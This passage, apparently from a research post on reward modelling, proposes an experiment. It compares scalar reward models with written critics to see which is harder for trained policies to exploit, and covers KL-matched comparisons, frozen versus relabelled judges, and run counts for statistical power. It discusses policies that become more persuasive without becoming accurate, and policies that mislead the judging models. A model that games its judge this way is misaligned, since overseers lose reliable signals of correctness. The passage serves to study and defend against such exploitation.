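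The original result is still evidence that a policy can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when its judge can't check the facts. It provides little evidence about how often this happens when the policy and the judge both have the material they need.

### Comparing scores and critics under equal pressure

A fair test would again need a scalar model and a critic trained from the same base model on the same data. The critic would reason in writing and then return a finely graded score, so policies trained against either one would receive a single number. A third group of policies could also receive the critic's text, to separate the benefit of its scores from the benefit of its written feedback.

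The researchers should compare policies at the same KL distance from the starting policy, and report how many answers each judge had scored by then, because equal numbers of training steps would not mean equal pressure, as the change of learning rate in the debate experiment shows. Half the runs would keep the judge frozen. In the other half, experts would regularly label the same number of top-rated answers from each policy, and the researchers would train the judge on those labels.

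The problems should have known answers that are withheld from both judges, and many should be hard for the starting policy. At each distance, the researchers would check the final answers, have experts read a sample of the reasoning, and measure the judge's detection and false-alarm rates on the policy's current answers. Another language model should not make the final assessment, since a policy that misleads one model may mislead others.

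Three runs per judge would be too few. If policies exploited one judge in all three runs and the other in only one, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. If there were ten runs per judge, and policies exploited one judge in all ten and the other in three, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time.

If the critic's detection rate fell more slowly than the scalar model's at the same KL distance, written critiques would be harder to exploit than scores. If both detection rates collapsed when the models were frozen but held up when they were updated, developers would gain more from new labels than from changing the feedback format.
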